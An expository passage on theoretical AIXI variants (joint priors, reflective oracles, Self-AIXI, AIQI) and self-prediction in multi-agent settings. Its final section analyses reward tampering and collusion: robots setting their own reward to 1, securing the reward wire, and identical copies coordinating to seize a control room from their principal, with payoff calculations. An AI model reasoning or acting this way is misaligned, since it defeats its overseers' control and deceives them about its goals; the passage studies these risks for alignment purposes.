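The universal prior is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol may sum to less than 1. Suppose the agent has just chosen 1, and the joint prior gives 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.01 to a reward of 0. The missing 0.39 belongs to programs that print the action and then nothing more. Normalising divides each probability by their sum, which raises the probability of the correct reward to 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98.

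Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised joint prior learns any computable deterministic environment on every action sequence. It therefore learns an environment where the reward equals the action, even on the adversary's sequence.

Together, the two results show that the unnormalised prior falls short only because it keeps assigning probability to the interaction breaking off. After normalising, the probability of the correct reward approaches 1, so the probability of the wrong reward approaches 0, as it must also do without normalising. A computation can detect that a program has printed a wrong reward, but it can't tell in general whether a program that hasn't printed a reward ever will.

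Nobody has shown whether normalising helps in random environments. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to such environments. They would also like a proof of fast learning like the one for AIXI.

They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a harmful series of actions itself. Its behaviour is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual guarantee for Bayesian learners, that the truth is among the hypotheses, doesn't apply. But an incomputable series need not be harmful. In the test environment, the best policy is to always choose 1. That series is computable, so an agent that settled on it would learn to predict its rewards.

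Another repair keeps only each universe's predictions of percepts, which turns it into an environment, and then averages these environments. A universe then no longer gains or loses weight based on how well it predicts actions. Wyeth and Hutter show that the resulting mixture gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's prior gives it, so it can't fail on the test environment as the joint prior does. But the agent can no longer use its own actions as evidence about the world.

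### Reflective oracles

A more thorough remedy is to make the agent one of its own hypotheses, but simply adding it to the list of hypotheses doesn't work. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out its best reply. The first agent's reply may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and perhaps its reply, which may then be missing from the first agent's list, and so on. The same problem prevents AIXI from considering any environment that contains another AIXI.

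In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a solution using *reflective oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle.

The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. For example, a machine could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong.

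An agent with such an oracle can compute its best action, up to random choices between equally good ones. Its behaviour therefore belongs to the same class as its hypotheses. *Reflective AIXI* uses the oracle to consider environments that contain other reflective AIXIs, but it still takes its own actions as inputs and receives its reward in the percept.

Machines that never finish leave some probability missing, and the oracle also assigns this probability to one of the possible outputs. This closes the gap that misled joint AIXI, though the assignment can be arbitrary.

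No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an advantage over AIXI, which may be harder to compute. They think the main limitation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly makes itself more capable.

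### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, from 2023, predicts its own policy instead of working out the best plan at every step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give it two separate sets of beliefs. One covers the environments it might be in, and only percepts change it. The other covers the policies it might be following, and only actions change it. The agent values an action by the rewards it expects if it then carries on as its self-model predicts:

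Q(a) = Σ_π Σ_ν ω(π) · w(ν) · Q(a; π, ν)

Here ω(π) is the current weight of policy π, w(ν) is the weight of environment ν, and Q(a; π, ν) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in ν and follows π afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

Each choice is therefore at least as good as what the self-model predicted, and the self-model then learns from that choice. Once the agent can predict the choices it makes by looking one step ahead, looking one step beyond those predictions amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on.

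Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The agent's own policy must be among those it considers, and its self-model must not be much worse after unusual actions than after usual ones. They also compare rough approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation does better in three and equally well in two.

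The second assumption is the more doubtful one. Wyeth says it essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example, which he credits to a user called Diffractor, of how it can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI plans to jump in and swim, but Self-AIXI has never been in the water and may doubt that it would swim. If reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.6 and drowning is worth 0, Self-AIXI jumps only if it thinks it has more than a 60 per cent chance of swimming. Otherwise it stays on the island and never learns whether it would have swum.

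Meulemans and colleagues show that the assumption fails for the universal mixtures they study. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the assumption by making their version of Self-AIXI explore, taking a random action with a small fixed probability. They prove that this agent eventually performs almost as well as the best possible policy if its hypotheses include its own behaviour, which reflective oracles can ensure.

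On the island, exploration eventually makes the agent jump, and it can then learn that it usually swims. But it may also sink at random and drown. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the agent only with what is still possible, because no policy could do better once the agent has drowned.

Kim and Lee also propose an agent called AIQI that has no model of the environment. It predicts its *return*, the discounted total of its future rewards, from the returns that followed earlier actions. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except for occasional random actions. The same kind of guarantee holds for AIQI.

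### A robot that expects to malfunction

Wyeth combines these ideas in an agent he calls *self-reflective AIXI*. It has a single prior over actions and percepts, like joint AIXI, but this prior uses a reflective oracle, which lets the prior include the agent itself. Like Self-AIXI, the agent chooses only its current action and predicts later ones. The reward is again part of the percept.

Predicting its own actions helps an agent when something interferes with its decisions. Wyeth describes an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, because it always plans to behave properly next time.

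Suppose good work in such a room earns 1, misbehaving earns 0, and working in the corridor earns 0.5. If the robot has misbehaved on 80 per cent of its visits, self-reflective AIXI expects to do so again. It values the room at about 0.2 and stays in the corridor, whereas AIXI values the room at 1.

The drawback is the same lack of self-trust that keeps the swimmer on its island. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent that is nearly certain it will keep choosing this way performs nearly optimally. He later added a note that the theorem is broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally take. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

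### Agents that recognise their copies

Meulemans and colleagues apply joint prediction to worlds with several agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so an agent that reasons causally defects.

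An agent that predicts itself and the other player together may notice that they behave alike. If it thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected reward of 0.6q and defecting has an expected reward of 0.2q + (1 − q). Cooperating is better when q exceeds about 71 per cent. Two copies that recognise each other will therefore cooperate, although neither causes the other to do so.

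The universal prior encourages this kind of reasoning. Suppose each player's program takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two unrelated players then takes about 2,000 bits to describe. A universe with two copies of the same player takes little more than 1,000, so it starts with far more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under the universal prior, beliefs about the agent's policy and beliefs about its environment are always linked in this way, and that the link is arbitrarily strong for some pairs.

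Wyeth argues that, with a reflective oracle, a joint prior and a pair of separate priors give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so the choice between them makes little difference. This result is compatible with the previous one, though they seem opposed, because priors can weight individual universes very differently and still give whole histories similar total probabilities. The constant factor can also be large enough to change an agent's early decisions.

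Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles so that their agents' hypotheses can include the agents themselves. They also design an alternative oracle that answers questions about the universal mixture itself. This oracle leaves out the probability of programs that never finish, which brings it closer to Solomonoff's original theory, but all agents that use it must share one prior.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee good behaviour. An agent that expects any departure from its current policy to cause a catastrophe will keep to that policy and never test the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in their general setting, for any combination of deterministic policies there is some set of beliefs that stabilises it in this way.

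### Whether self-prediction changes the motive

The agents differ in what they predict and in what they assume about their later actions:

| Agent | Predicts | Later actions in its plans |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts, given its actions | The best available |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | The best available |
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts, given its actions, in worlds with similar agents | The best available |
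| Self-AIXI | Its policy and its environment, separately | Those it predicts |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts together | Those it predicts |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | Actions and percepts together | The best available, or after some steps those it predicts |
| AIQI | Its own return | None explicitly |

In every case, the reward is a number that the agent receives, and the agent maximises its expected total. None of the definitions distinguishes a reward the principal meant to give from one the agent produced by altering the channel. A robot that can set its received reward to 1 therefore has the same motive to do so as AIXI has. Catt and colleagues consider it a safety advantage that people can inspect Self-AIXI's self-model separately. An inspector might see from the self-model that the robot is likely to tamper with its reward, but the self-model gives the robot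 no reason to avoid tampering.

Self-prediction can change whether the agent acts on the motive. Suppose two identical robots can seize the control room only if both try. Success brings each a reward of 1, failure brings 0, and honest work earns 0.6. A robot that thinks the other has a 50 per cent chance of trying values the attempt at 0.5 and keeps working. A robot that is sure the other is its copy and will make the same choice values the attempt at 1 and tries. This is the same reasoning that produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it helps the robots cooperate against their principal.

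A lack of self-trust works in the other direction, but only weakly. In the earlier plan, the robot spends 50 cycles securing the reward wire and the charger, then collects 1 in each of the remaining 950. A self-predicting robot may expect to drop the plan after one step and return to honest work at 0.6 a cycle. It would then lose only 0.6, while success would bring about 350 more than honest work. If the plan is certain to work when completed, the robot will start if it thinks its chance of carrying on is better than about one in 600.

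The theorems showing that these agents perform well also imply that they lack such accidental protection. AIXI might never discover a device that sets its reward to 1, but Kim and Lee's agents keep trying actions at random. Suppose such a device is always one step away, and each later reward is worth 99 per cent of the one before. On a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, going to the device is worth at least 0.99, and honest work that earns 0.6 per step is worth 0.6. If the agents are set to come within 0.1 of the best possible value, and their hypotheses cover this world, they can't keep working honestly forever.

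A designer could change the motive only by combining self-prediction with a different goal. Wyeth suggests studying one such case in future, in which an idealised person and an equally powerful idealised machine both pursue the person's goals. The machine has to learn what those goals are, and reflective oracles would let each agent reason about the other. The machine would treat the person's behaviour as evidence about the goals, so the designer would again have to make sure that the machine gains nothing by altering that evidence.
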